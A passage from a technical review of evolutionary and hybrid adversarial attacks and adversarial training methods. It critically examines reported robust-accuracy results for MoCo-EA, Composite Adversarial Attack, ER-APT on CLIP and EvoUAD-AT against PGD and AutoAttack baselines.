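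MoCo-EA's gradient steps fail here just as PGD's do. The control point starts halfway between the parents and stays there because the gradient is zero, so Bézier crossover only chooses good points on a straight line. At first this is a disadvantage, because the average of two random perturbations pushes only about 5% of values across a jump, instead of 8%. The rest of the evolutionary loop still works. It starts with 30 random candidates, scores each with a forward pass, and applies selection and a little mutation.

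So the 53.8% is a result for gradient-free search. Kim and colleagues reasonably attribute it to the population, but it should then be compared with other gradient-free attacks. Their own baseline with element-wise crossover would have been an obvious choice, but they do not report its score in this setting. Another useful control would be to draw as many random perturbations as MoCo-EA evaluates and keep the best.

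AutoAttack's score of zero is hard to believe. On 7,510 images, 0.0% means at most three successes, while PGD had about 1,014. AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which makes up to 5,000 queries per image without using a gradient and should at least match random noise. Kim and colleagues do not explain the zero. If they ran only the gradient-based parts of AutoAttack, that could explain both this result and the weak one on the adversarially trained network, but it would not explain why AutoAttack matched PGD on ImageNet under the same rounding.

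The standard way to attack a defence like this, used by Athalye and colleagues in 2018, is to substitute a usable gradient. The attack keeps the rounding when it computes the model's output, but replaces it with a smooth function when it computes the gradient. The simplest substitute for rounding is a function that returns its input unchanged. Suppose PGD follows the substituted gradient and raises a pixel from 0.28 to 0.31. The model now rounds that pixel to 0.4 instead of 0.2, so the network's input changes by 0.2.

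A short calculation suggests that this would work well. If PGD pushes every colour value by the full budget in its harmful direction, about 16% of values cross a jump. Each of those moves by 0.2, so the average movement over all values is

$$0.157 \times 0.2 \approx 0.031$$

which is the original budget. Rounding concentrates the attack on fewer pixels without reducing its total size. If the loss is close to linear, the attack should therefore do about as much damage as it would without rounding, and ordinary networks without rounding rarely withstand PGD. Kim and colleagues report no attack with a substituted gradient. Their result demonstrates that MoCo-EA can keep searching when it has no gradient, but it gives no reason to think that an adapted version of PGD would miss the same adversarial examples.

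### GenGradAttack and estimated gradients

GenGradAttack works in a different setting, where the attacker has only black-box access and must estimate gradients from queries. Agarwal and Pope compared it with GenAttack on targeted attacks. The query counts are medians over successful attacks.

| Target model | GenAttack: success | GenAttack: queries | GenGradAttack: success | GenGradAttack: queries |
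|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST network | 94.25% | 996 | 95.06% | 556 |
| Inception-v3 | 100% | 11,201 | 100% | 7,254 |
| Inception-v3, adversarially trained | 95% | 21,329 | 96% | 12,623 |

The success rates are nearly equal, so the claimed benefit is in queries. Even the small advantage on MNIST is uncertain, because the paper's abstract gives GenAttack's success rate there as 100%, not 94.25%. A white-box gradient attack that Agarwal and Pope included for comparison succeeded on every image for all three models, so an attacker who has the true gradient learns nothing from these success rates.

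The query counts seem too low even for tiny images, as they did earlier for Inception-v3. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so a full gradient estimate by central differences takes 1,568 queries, nearly three times the reported median for a whole attack. The running times also suggest that the counts omit much of the attack's work. One ImageNet attack took 367 seconds for 96 queries, and another took almost six hours for 5,986. Both took more than three and a half seconds per query, whereas one pass through Inception-v3 normally takes a small fraction of a second.

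If the counts are right, the combination roughly halves the number of queries on two of the three models. Agarwal and Pope do not test how much of this reduction comes from the gradient stage or compare the attack with newer black-box methods such as Square Attack.

### Evolving the attack procedure

Evolutionary search can also optimize the attack procedure instead of the perturbation. In Composite Adversarial Attack, each member of the population is a sequence of existing attacks, with a perturbation size and number of steps for each. Crossover and mutation modify these sequences. When a sequence runs, the first attack perturbs the image, each later attack starts from the previous one's output, and a projection keeps the accumulated perturbation within the budget.

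Mao and colleagues assembled a pool of 32 operations, only six of which are $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Those six and an operation that does nothing, with eight possible values each for size and number of steps, give about 90 million possible sequences of three. They searched this space with NSGA-II, a multi-objective genetic algorithm, to minimize both robust accuracy and the number of gradient evaluations.

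For the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the search settled on this sequence:

1. Fifty steps of a multi-targeted attack, which tries to produce several different wrong labels in turn.
2. Twenty-five more steps of the same attack.
3. One hundred and twenty-five steps of an attack that uses the margin between class scores as its loss.

All three are gradient attacks, and all three use the full budget. The variety comes from changing the target label and the loss.

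NSGA-II found better sequences than the other search methods Mao and colleagues tried. Its best sequence left 49.18% accuracy, compared with 50.02% for Bayesian optimization and 51.44% for reinforcement learning, which both took longer. The best of 100 random sequences left 52.09%, but that search took eight hours, while NSGA-II had three days of GPU time. Random search was also a weak baseline, since the multi-targeted attack alone left 50.12%.

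On seven defended CIFAR-10 models, attack sequences evolved for each model left accuracy 0.07 to 0.87 percentage points lower than AutoAttack did. PGD with ten restarts left it 1.06 to 8.60 points higher than AutoAttack, and PGD with output-diversified starts left it at most 0.47 points higher. On six of the models, diversified starts closed at least 89% of the gap between PGD and the evolved sequence, though they used about three times as many gradient evaluations as PGD. On the seventh, a classifier also trained as a generative model of images, they closed only 31%.

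Mao and colleagues found much larger effects when they dropped the budget. Two models trained to tell birds from bicycles kept at least 95% accuracy under each of several separate attacks, including image corruptions and small shifts or rotations. Evolved sequences of attacks reduced their accuracy to 7.9% and 4.0%. One sequence the search found for this setting applies artificial fog twice and then adds a bounded perturbation. Each extra step moves the image further from the original, so the experiment measures how models cope with compound changes and provides little evidence about what PGD misses within a fixed budget.

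In *A Multi-objective Memetic Algorithm for Auto Adversarial Attack Optimization Design*, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2022) enlarged the search by also varying the loss function and whether each attack in a sequence starts from the clean image or from an earlier attack's output. They combined NSGA-II with a local search that changes one element of a promising sequence at a time. This makes the method memetic, although the local search uses no gradient. To save time, they scored each sequence on only 36 images in early generations.

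They compared the evolved attack with AutoAttack on 500 CIFAR-10 test images, so each image accounts for 0.2 percentage points. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the two attacks tied on four of eight defended models. The evolved attack succeeded on one more image than AutoAttack on two models, three more on another, and 21 more on the last.

Most of these gains are about as large as the variation between repeated runs. Sun and colleagues' attack left the same model at 56.4% accuracy in one comparison and 57.0% in another, a difference of three images. Only the gain of 21 images is clearly larger. On that model, accuracy was 54.8% under the only version of PGD in their comparison, 6.0% under AutoAttack and 1.8% under the evolved attack. Relying on PGD alone would therefore have greatly overstated the model's robustness. Under an $\ell_2$ budget, however, AutoAttack beat the evolved attack on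 the same model by 14 images.

For a PGD-trained network, the best sequence was 100 steps of the multi-targeted attack followed by a single step of FGSM from the clean image. The FGSM step can add very little, so against a standard defence this elaborate search produced nearly the same thing as one ordinary gradient attack.

A later method from Nafi and colleagues, DAASH, replaces the genetic search with a gradient-based one. It runs several base attacks on an image, takes a weighted average of their outputs and passes the result to another round of attacks. The averaging resembles linear crossover with many parents, but DAASH learns the weights by gradient descent instead of drawing them at random. Its objective rewards visual similarity as well as misclassification, and its main baselines are attacks designed to look natural, so its success rates are not comparable with robust accuracy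 under AutoAttack.

### Variety from gradients alone

Output diversification varies the starting point, and in 2020 tests by Tashiro and colleagues it lowered accuracy 1.6 percentage points further than ordinary PGD. Other methods vary the path, such as a conjugate-gradient attack, which combines each new gradient with the direction of the previous step. Distributionally Adversarial Attack, from 2018, resembles a population method in that its perturbations influence one another, but they belong to different images. A hybrid attack's population consists of competing perturbations of one image.

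On the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained, its best result was 88.7%, slightly better than PGD's. AutoAttack's original evaluation later reported 88.56% for Square Attack on an MNIST model from the same work. Square Attack beat both versions of PGD on eight of the nine MNIST models in that evaluation, so gradient attacks miss some adversarial examples that a gradient-free search can find. On CIFAR-10, however, a targeted version of PGD beat Square Attack on all 25 models tested at 8/255. Square Attack also improves one candidate at a time, so its success on MNIST is better evidence for random search than for crossover or a population.

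These results are several years old, and defended models have since improved. The most useful recent comparison is in Al-Najjar and Jelasity's 2026 conference paper, *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*. They tested variants of Auto-PGD (APGD), the self-adjusting version of PGD in AutoAttack, changing mainly the loss function.

Cross-entropy depends on the scale of the model's class scores. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) does not. If $z_y$ is the score of the correct class and $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest scores, then

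$$L_{\mathrm{DLR}} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

Multiplying every score by ten leaves this ratio unchanged. It becomes positive once a wrong class has the highest score.

Al-Najjar and Jelasity's simplest variant uses cross-entropy to initialize the attack and DLR for the main run. An improved version, Variant A+, adds a few early steps that push the image away from its tenth most likely class. They compared both variants with targeted APGD, which runs separately against several wrong labels and takes about five to seven times as long on the networks below. The table gives robust accuracy for three networks of the same design (WRN-28-10), each trained on a different dataset.

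| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 70.28% | 44.06% | 37.43% |
| APGD, DLR | 68.23% | 39.59% | 32.52% |
| Variant A+ | 67.44% | 38.94% | 31.40% |
| Targeted APGD | 67.29% | 38.81% | 31.28% |
| Targeted APGD and Variant A+ together | 67.25% | 38.79% | 31.28% |

Replacing cross-entropy with Variant A+ lowers accuracy by 2.8 to 6.0 percentage points at almost the same running time. Variant A+ came within 0.18 points of targeted APGD on eleven of the study's twelve models and within 0.70 on the other. Both attacks use gradients throughout, and neither keeps a population.

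Adding any of the untargeted variants to targeted APGD lowered accuracy by at most 0.20 points, or 20 images in 10,000. MoCo-EA's lead over AutoAttack in Kim and colleagues' test was about the same size, at 17 images, so even if that lead is real, it is no more than another gradient attack can contribute. The agreement between these gradient attacks does not prove that they have found every vulnerable image, since they all rely on the same gradients and could miss the same images.

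A hybrid would have to find something in that remainder. MoCo-EA has not been fairly tested on it, because its crossover maximizes cross-entropy, the weakest loss in the table. Bézier crossover would work just as well with DLR, or with a different target label for each pair of parents. Comparing that version with targeted APGD on the same images would separate the effect of the population from the effect of the loss, which Kim and colleagues' comparisons cannot do.

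## Training experiments with evolved examples

A hybrid attack that barely beats PGD could still produce better training data, because a model may learn more from several different perturbations of an image than from the strongest one alone. Two methods for images test this idea. ER-APT trains on a population of evolved perturbations, and EvoUAD-AT evolves changes to the network's internal values instead. Both score higher than most of the methods they were compared with, but both also change other parts of training, so the control experiments are better evidence for the idea than the overall scores.

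### ER-APT's scores on CLIP

Jia and colleagues tested ER-APT on a version of CLIP that uses ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, to process images. They used eleven datasets, including ImageNet and collections of pets, aircraft, textures, satellite images and human actions, and trained on one to sixteen images per class. They mainly compared ER-APT with FAP, which Zhou and colleagues published in 2024. FAP also tunes prompts for both images and text, but trains on one PGD perturbation per image.

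Both methods attacked the training images with two gradient steps and a budget of 1/255. Jia and colleagues then measured robust accuracy under 100-step PGD. The table gives averages over the eleven datasets, with 16 training images per class.

| Test | Clean accuracy, FAP | Clean accuracy, ER-APT | Robust accuracy, FAP | Robust accuracy, ER-APT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and testing on all classes | 65.32% | 66.60% | 34.61% | 36.22% |
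| Training on some classes, testing on those | 70.52% | 71.76% | 38.05% | 41.81% |
| Training on some classes, testing on the others | 49.58% | 53.88% | 21.86% | 26.29% |
| Training on ImageNet only | 47.76% | 49.39% | 24.23% | 25.54% |

ER-APT adds between 1.3 and 4.4 percentage points to FAP's robust accuracy. When both methods trained on all classes, ER-APT had the best robust accuracy on ten of the eleven datasets. Without tuning, CLIP has 61.91% clean accuracy and 4.26% robust accuracy, so most of the robustness comes from adversarial training itself.

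Clean accuracy rose as well, and both gains were largest on classes not used to train the prompts. ER-APT's three perturbations of each image may act like extra training data and keep the prompts from overfitting a small set of images. A stronger training attack alone is a less likely explanation, because stronger attacks usually lower clean accuracy as they raise robustness. If the perturbations do act like extra data, random ones might help as much as evolved ones.

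The results for smaller training sets probably contain a copying error. Jia and colleagues list ER-APT's clean accuracy on the Food101 dataset as 58.60%, 75.87% and 83.70% with two, four and eight images per class, but only 65.70% with 16. The first three figures almost match the 58.60%, 75.83% and 83.77% listed for Flowers102. Robust accuracy on Food101 also falls, from 55.63% with eight images per class to 26.87% with 16. Leaving out Food101 changes the average gain a good deal.

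| Images per class | Gain in robust accuracy over FAP, all datasets | Gain without Food101 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.18 points | 2.10 points |
| 2 | 3.84 points | 2.83 points |
| 4 | 5.46 points | 3.70 points |
| 8 | 4.35 points | 1.54 points |
| 16 | 1.61 points | 1.75 points |

ER-APT still leads throughout, by about 1.5 to 3.7 points.

Jia and colleagues also ran AutoAttack with the same budget, under which FAP averaged 37.45% accuracy and ER-APT 40.74%. Both figures are higher than under PGD, although AutoAttack should be the stronger attack. On ImageNet, FAP's accuracy was 41.87% under AutoAttack and about 23% under PGD, while on Caltech101, a set of everyday objects, it was 24.53% under AutoAttack and 67.33% under PGD. Mislabelled columns could explain the mismatches on single datasets, but not the higher averages. The two tests must have differed in some way that the paper does not explain,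 so the AutoAttack result only weakly confirms the gain under PGD. More than a third of ER-APT's average lead under AutoAttack also comes from one dataset, UCF101, where FAP scored 38.10% and ER-APT 52.03%.

### Separating the population from the loss weights

ER-APT differs from FAP in its evolved population and also in how it weights the training loss. That loss has a clean part and an adversarial part. FAP fixes their weights at 1.0 and 1.5, while ER-APT adjusts them after each epoch (one pass through the training data) and gives less weight to the part that is falling faster. If $w_{\text{acc}}$ and $w_{\text{rob}}$ are the ratios of each part's loss to its value one epoch earlier, the clean weight is multiplied by

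$$\frac{2\,e^{w_{\text{acc}}/T}}{e^{w_{\text{acc}}/T} + e^{w_{\text{rob}}/T}}$$

and the adversarial weight by the same expression with the two ratios exchanged. The temperature $T$ is 1 in the main experiments. Suppose the clean loss falls by 10% while the adversarial loss stays the same. The multipliers are then 0.95 and 1.05, so the weights become 0.95 and about 1.57. This is a small change from FAP's values.

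The ablation by Jia and colleagues also suggests that most of the gain comes from the evolved population rather than the loss weights. Removing either component alone lowered almost every score, but the drop was much larger without the population.

The improvement may not come from mutation and crossover, because removing the whole evolutionary component also removes the extra random starts, the selection by loss and the extra training examples. Jia and colleagues write that they matched PGD's step size and number of iterations for fairness, but each ER-APT iteration computes nine gradients per image, while ordinary PGD computes one. They did not compare ER-APT with nine PGD restarts.

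Changing the population size gives a hint about what matters. The table shows robust accuracy on three datasets with 16 images per class.

| Population | Examples kept for training | OxfordPets | Caltech101 | DTD (textures) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAP, one perturbation | 1 | 41.00% | 67.33% | 31.33% | 46.55% |
| 6 | 2 | 43.13% | 69.07% | 31.43% | 47.88% |
| 9 | 3 | 43.50% | 70.53% | 32.03% | 48.69% |
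| 12 | 4 | 42.57% | 70.97% | 31.97% | 48.50% |
| 15 | 5 | 43.20% | 70.63% | 32.30% | 48.71% |

A population of six achieves about 60% of the average gain, and populations larger than nine bring no clear further improvement. Ordinary random restarts could easily produce the same pattern, because each extra start is less likely than the last to find something new.

The tests of mutation strength are harder to interpret. Halving the strength lowered robust accuracy by 2.20 points on OxfordPets but raised it by 0.40 on DTD. Doubling it lowered accuracy on all three datasets, by 0.30 to 0.60 points. The large drop on OxfordPets is surprising because mutation at its usual strength adds only a hundredth of the population's starting variance. Similarly, halving the temperature $T$ lowered accuracy on DTD by 1.40 points, although it changes the loss weights by only a few percent.

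These swings suggest that repeated training runs differ by about a point on a single dataset. Jia and colleagues averaged every result over three random seeds but give no standard deviations. An average over eleven datasets should vary less than the result on any one dataset, so the overall gain is more believable than the small differences between settings. All these figures come from Jia and colleagues, who developed ER-APT and have released their code.

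### ER-APT's coverage guarantee

Jia and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why a diverse population should help. They assume that the loss changes by at most $C$ times the distance between two perturbations, and that training has brought the population's average loss down to $\gamma$ or less. The theorem then states that for every perturbation $\delta$ within the budget,

$$L(\delta) \le \gamma + C\eta$$

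where $\eta$ is a distance within which $\delta$ has some member of the population. More diversity is supposed to make $\eta$ smaller and so tighten the bound.

The proof requires a low loss at the member closest to $\delta$, which a low average loss does not guarantee. Replacing the average with the highest loss in the population would fix this.

Diversity does not tighten the bound either, at least when $\eta$ is measured in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, as the attack's budget is. If a population has fewer members than the image has colour values, we can build a perturbation that is within the budget but at least $\varepsilon$ away from every member. To do this, we assign a different colour value to each member and push that value to whichever end of its range is farther from the member's own. The clean image alone is within $\varepsilon$ of everything in the budget, so by this measure no such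 population, however diverse, covers the budget better than the clean image does.

Jia and colleagues add that their bound is stronger than standard adversarial training's whenever $\gamma + C\eta$ is below the maximum loss in the budget. If the theorem were true, that maximum would be at most $\gamma + C\eta$, so this could never happen. The case for ER-APT therefore depends on its experiments.

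### How EvoUAD-AT evolves features

Dong, Yu and colleagues introduced EvoUAD-AT in *Survival of the Fittest Perturbations* and compared it with methods published as late as 2026. EvoUAD-AT makes one adversarial image with PGD, then evolves variations of the features the network computes from it.

In a convolutional network, features come in channels. Each channel is a grid of numbers that records how strongly some pattern appears at each place in the image. EvoUAD-AT summarizes each channel by its mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and these are what it evolves. Given new values $\mu'$ and $\sigma'$, it changes the channel's features $f$ to

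$$f' = \sigma'\,\frac{f - \mu}{\sigma} + \mu'$$

For example, a channel with the two values 1 and 3 has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. With a new mean of 2.5 and a new standard deviation of 2, the values become 0.5 and 4.5. The channel has a higher average and more contrast, but it still responds most strongly in the same place. The search can therefore adjust the values across a whole channel, but it can't move a pattern from one part of the image to another.

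For ResNet-18, a common image classifier, Dong, Yu and colleagues apply this after the network's second block. The block has 128 channels, which gives 256 numbers to evolve for each image. Each time training reaches an image, it goes through these steps:

1. Ten steps of PGD produce an adversarial image. Its features are the anchor, the point around which the search takes place.
2. The method measures how much each of the 256 numbers varied over the last five PGD steps. This sets the scale of the search, so a number that PGD changed a lot can also change a lot in the candidates.
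3. It draws eight candidates from a normal distribution and pulls back any that lie too far from the anchor.
4. It ranks the candidates by how much the network's predicted probabilities for them differ from those for a reference image. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.
5. The best four candidates update the distribution, and the best two go into the training loss, with weights of 65% and 35%.
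6. The method stores the updated distribution for that image and starts from it in the next epoch.

The reference image in step 4 is the clean image after one gradient step that lowers the loss. If the network misclassifies the clean image, this step moves the reference towards the correct answer, so that training does not pull the adversarial features towards the wrong answer.

Step 5 updates the distribution much as CMA-ES does. ER-APT starts from new random perturbations every time training reaches an image, whereas EvoUAD-AT carries over 769 numbers for each image from one epoch to the next. These numbers describe where to search and how widely, and the candidates themselves are discarded. EvoUAD-AT runs one generation per epoch for 100 epochs, so the search for each image lasts 100 generations while the network keeps changing.

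The PGD path also affects the shape of the distribution, whose covariance is

$$\Sigma = s^2\left(\gamma\,\mathrm{diag}(c) + \frac{1-\gamma}{r}\,BB^{\mathsf T}\right)$$

Here $s$ is the step size, $c$ holds a separate variance for each number, and the columns of $B$ are the $r$ directions in which the numbers moved during the last few PGD steps. The mixing weight $\gamma$ is unrelated to the $\gamma$ in ER-APT's theorem. Dong, Yu and colleagues set $\gamma = 0.5$ and use at most four directions.

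At the start of training, $s$ and every entry of $c$ equal 1. The variance is 0.5 in an ordinary direction and $0.5 + 0.5/4 = 0.625$ along each of four path directions. Summed over all 256 dimensions, the path contributes 0.5 of the total variance of 128.5, or about 0.4%. PGD therefore guides the search mostly through the anchor and the scale, and very little through the directions of its steps.

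### EvoUAD-AT's results

The natural baseline for EvoUAD-AT is TRADES, a form of adversarial training that keeps the network's predictions on perturbed images close to those on clean ones. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack, with perturbations of up to 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on the other datasets. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers.

| Dataset and network | TRADES | Best other method | EvoUAD-AT |
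|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 48.88% | 50.34% | 52.02% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 23.14% | 26.37% | 27.39% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 52.62% | 52.62% | 53.51% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 34.99% | 36.69% | 37.40% |

Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 also rose, from 82.45% with TRADES to 86.83% with EvoUAD-AT. With a much larger network and a million synthetic training images, EvoUAD-AT reached 66.25% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 65.54% for the method it extended. This 0.7-point lead is less than half its 1.7-point lead over the best rival on ResNet-18. One explanation is that the extra images already supply some of the variety that evolved features provide.

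Dong, Yu and colleagues do not state how many times they trained each model. One configuration appears in two of their tables with robust accuracies of 50.49% and 50.41%, which suggests small variation, but two figures are too few to measure it. They also tried five places in the network for the evolved features, with robust accuracy ranging from 50.83% to 52.02%. The main results use the best place, but even the worst beat the best competing method on CIFAR-10, by only half a percentage point.

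The benefit extended to some image changes not used in training. Dong, Yu and colleagues trained networks with a small budget of 1/255 and tested them on corrupted images. Networks trained with EvoUAD-AT classified 84.21% correctly, compared with 82.75% for the best rival. For networks trained at 8/255, EvoUAD-AT beat TRADES under AutoAttack at every tested budget up to 14/255, but TRADES was ahead by 0.76 points at 16/255.

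Dong, Yu and colleagues added evolved features to RS-FGSM, a fast form of adversarial training that takes a single gradient step from a random start. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, robust accuracy rose from 46.15% to 46.82%, but at 10/255 and 12/255 it was 0.00% both with and without the evolved features. Mądry and colleagues saw the same kind of collapse after FGSM training. The evolved features start from the image that the training attack found. If that image is no longer harmful, varying its features evidently does not make up for the perturbations that the attack missed.

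### What selection adds to random variation

The full method combines evolved features with two parts that don't involve evolution. One matches the channel statistics of the improved reference image to those of the adversarial image. The other trains the network to have similar gradients on the two images. Dong, Yu and colleagues added these parts to TRADES in stages, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

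| Training method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 82.45% | 48.88% |
| With evolved features | 85.35% | 50.49% |
| With evolved features and reference matching | 86.34% | 50.49% |
| With evolved features and gradient matching | 85.68% | 51.15% |
| With all three | 86.83% | 52.02% |

Evolved features account for 1.61 of the 3.14 points gained under AutoAttack. The table has no row for the other two parts together without evolved features, so it is unknown how much the full method would lose if only evolution were removed.

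Even the 1.61 points combine the effect of training on varied features with the effect of using evolution to choose them. Dong, Yu and colleagues also describe AUM, a simpler version of their evolutionary method, EvoAUM. AUM adds random changes to the channel statistics without ranking the candidates or adapting the distribution. If AUM and EvoAUM used the same search scale and trained on the same number of candidates, any remaining difference between them would come from selection and adaptation. The paper does not report this comparison, the most important missing experiment for EvoUAD-AT.

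The closest substitute replaces the evolved statistics with random draws. AutoAttack accuracy was 47.86% with draws centred on the adversarial image's statistics, 45.62% with draws centred on the clean image's statistics, and 43.29% with draws centred on zero. All three did worse than TRADES with no added variation, so variety alone is not enough. But these draws all had a variance of 1, while EvoAUM sets the size of its changes from the PGD path. The 2.63-point gap between EvoAUM and the best random version could therefore come largely from the size of the changes.

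A comparison with PGD restarts says more about evolution's value. It uses several adversarial images per training image, each from a different random start.

| Source of variety | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.45% | 48.88% |
| 3 random starts | 84.16% | 49.24% |
| 5 random starts | 84.80% | 49.79% |
| 10 random starts | 85.18% | 50.43% |
| 15 random starts | 85.07% | 50.57% |
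| EvoAUM | 85.25% | 50.41% |

EvoAUM matches ten random starts almost exactly, in about a seventh of the training time. Evolution therefore provides the benefit of restarts faster here, with no sign of robustness that restarts cannot reach. Random AUM would be just as fast, so even the time saved may come more from working with features than from evolution.

The restarts also give some support to the idea behind both methods. Using ten starts instead of one raised robust accuracy by 1.55 points and also raised clean accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with the view that training needs only the single worst perturbation. However, it is not entirely clear how the experiment used the extra images. The paper's text describes them as multiple adversarial examples, but the results heading describes a comparison of "uncertainty estimation", so the extra images may have served only to estimate how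 much the features vary.

### Bounds on features, not images

Dong, Yu and colleagues prove two results about the evolved features. One bounds the average fitness of the selected candidates. This average is at least that of a random draw from the search distribution, as expected, since selection keeps the best candidates. It is at most the highest average fitness of any distribution within a certain KL divergence of the starting distribution.

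With the paper's settings, that divergence is about 99,000, while moving the starting distribution to the edge of the search region takes a divergence of only 288. The limit therefore allows distributions that put almost all their probability on the worst point in the region, so it adds little to the trivial fact that no candidate can be worse than that point.

The second result bounds the probability that the network misclassifies a candidate, provided that it classifies the reference image correctly and with confidence:

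$$\Pr(\text{mistake}) \le \min\left\{1,\; \frac{\hat H + e_N}{c_0}\right\}$$

Here $\hat H$ is the weighted fitness of the selected candidates, $c_0$ is the lowest fitness that a misclassified candidate can have, and $e_N$ allows for the small number $N$ of candidates. With eight candidates and 95% confidence, $e_N$ is about 2.5 times the highest possible fitness, so the bound can fall below 100% only if the highest possible fitness is less than 0.4 times $c_0$. In that case no candidate could reach $c_0$, so the network would classify them all correctly and the bound would be unnecessary. The bound therefore gives no information at the paper's own settings.

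A tighter bound would still apply to features, not images. Dong, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that an evolved feature "need not correspond to an image within the input threat set", so there may be no image within the budget that produces it. PGD's budget limits changes to pixels, while the radius in step 3 limits changes to channel statistics, and neither limit implies the other. Training can therefore make the network resist features that no attacker could cause, while missing some that an attacker could, such as those in which a channel responds in a different place.

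Dong, Yu and colleagues plot the evolved features in two dimensions beside the features of adversarial images from random starts, as evidence that the evolved features are realistic. The two groups overlap considerably, but a two-dimensional plot shows little of how the features differ. A more direct test would search for an image within the budget that produces a given evolved feature, then measure how close the best image's feature comes to it.

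The gains under AutoAttack do not depend on this question, because AutoAttack attacks real images within the budget, but the explanation for the gains does. EvoUAD-AT may work because it covers adversarial examples that PGD misses, as its developers argue, or because perturbing internal features is a good regularizer whether or not the features are reachable.

### Training on evolved text

In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), GenAttack's first author, Alzantot, worked with other colleagues to evolve small wording changes that made language models give wrong answers. Training on the evolved texts did not make the models more robust.

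The attack replaces words with others of similar meaning and uses no gradients. *TextAttack* (2020), a software library for attacks on language models, includes a version with a population of 60 and up to 20 generations. This version considers up to eight replacements for each word, uses a language model to filter out those that do not fit the context, and changes at most 20% of the words. The library makes the attack easy to repeat but does not repeat the training experiment.

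Other researchers later used training on genetic examples as a baseline in *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages* (2020), which introduced MHA, an attack that tries to keep the changed sentences fluent. They mixed adversarial examples into the training data and trained new models from scratch. On film reviews, a model trained on genetic examples could not withstand MHA, while training on MHA's examples lowered the success rate of the genetic attack. The researchers attribute this to the greater fluency of MHA's sentences.

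They also measured ordinary accuracy on SNLI, a task in which a model decides how two sentences are related. They added 250 adversarial examples to training sets of 10,000, 30,000 and 100,000 sentence pairs. Fluent examples from a version of MHA improved accuracy at all three sizes. They beat the genetic examples at the two smaller sizes, where extra examples helped most, and did about as well at the largest.

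These retraining experiments kept the adversarial examples fixed while the new model trained, whereas ER-APT and EvoUAD-AT attack the current model at every step. Fixed examples exploit the weaknesses of an earlier model, and the new model can learn to handle those texts while developing other weaknesses. The negative result is therefore evidence against adding evolved examples to a dataset once, but much weaker evidence against evolving new ones during training.

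## Training experiments that get variety without evolution

Models can be trained on varied adversarial examples without evolution. In the EvoUAD-AT experiments, ten random starts per image raised robust accuracy as much as evolved features did. Other researchers have trained on samples from a learned distribution of perturbations, on examples made for other networks, and on attacks in several norms. If these simpler methods bring similar gains, the gains may come from variety and probably don't depend on evolution.

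Training can gain variety in three ways. It can use different perturbations of an image within one budget, as ER-APT's population does. It can use perturbations from different budgets or norms, which covers attacks outside the original limit. Or it can use more training images. Only the first is a direct alternative to a hybrid attack, but the other two help in judging how large the hybrid attack's gains are.

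Most of these experiments date from 2017 to 2020, and newer models score higher, so the comparisons within each study are more useful than the scores.

### A learned distribution of perturbations

In the basic version of Adversarial Distributional Training, Dong, Deng and colleagues learn a separate distribution of perturbations for each image. The change to colour value $j$ is

$$\delta_j = \varepsilon\,\tanh(\mu_j + \sigma_j r_j), \qquad r_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1)$$

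The function $\tanh$ squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, so every sample stays within the budget. With a budget of 8, $\mu_j = 1$ and $\sigma_j = 0.5$, draws of −1, 0 and 1 for $r_j$ give changes of 3.7, 6.1 and 7.2.

PGD adjusts the perturbation itself, whereas this method adjusts $\mu$ and $\sigma$. It takes seven gradient steps per image, averaging the gradient over five samples at each step. The entropy bonus, which rewards spread, contains the logarithm of $\sigma$, which falls without limit as $\sigma$ approaches zero. Collapsing onto a single perturbation would therefore lower the objective by more than any gain in loss could raise it.

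Two faster versions train a second network, a generator, to do this for all images. One generator takes an image and outputs its $\mu$ and $\sigma$. The other takes an image and random noise and outputs a perturbation directly. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where an image counts as robust only if the classifier withstands every white-box attack in the test.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
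|---|---|---|
| PGD | 86.91% | 48.26% |
| Separate distribution for each image | 86.89% | 50.56% |
| Generator that outputs a distribution | 87.82% | 50.04% |
| Generator that outputs perturbations | 88.00% | 49.81% |

The basic version gained 2.3 points over PGD here, 2.6 on CIFAR-100 and 2.2 on SVHN. But it computes about five times as many gradients as PGD with the same number of steps, and Dong, Deng and colleagues did not compare it with five PGD restarts.

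The first generator is more informative because it keeps 1.8 of the 2.3 points while drawing only one perturbation per image at each training step. The classifier still trains on varied perturbations of each image, spread over successive visits to it. A population of examples at every visit, as in ER-APT, may therefore be unnecessary. PGD's random starts also vary its examples between visits, so the generator must add something else. This may be the entropy bonus, since increasing its weight generally improved robustness until the perturbations became too spread out.

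Dong, Deng and colleagues' method lost most of its advantage against a better PGD baseline. With a published training recipe that used early stopping and a well-chosen penalty on large weights, PGD training reached 54.20% accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack. The basic version of their method reached 55.01%, and the generator versions reached 54.58% and 54.43%. The basic version led PGD training by 0.8 points, compared with 2.3 under the same attack in the main experiment. The recipe also used a deeper network, so the better baseline may not explain the whole difference.

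Adding the method to TRADES also raised robust accuracy, from 52.64% to 54.21%, a gain of 1.57 points. In the EvoUAD-AT experiments, evolved features added 1.61 points to TRADES. Those experiments used a smaller network and AutoAttack, so the close match is partly luck, but a learned distribution clearly brings a gain of the same order without selection or crossover.

### Examples from other networks

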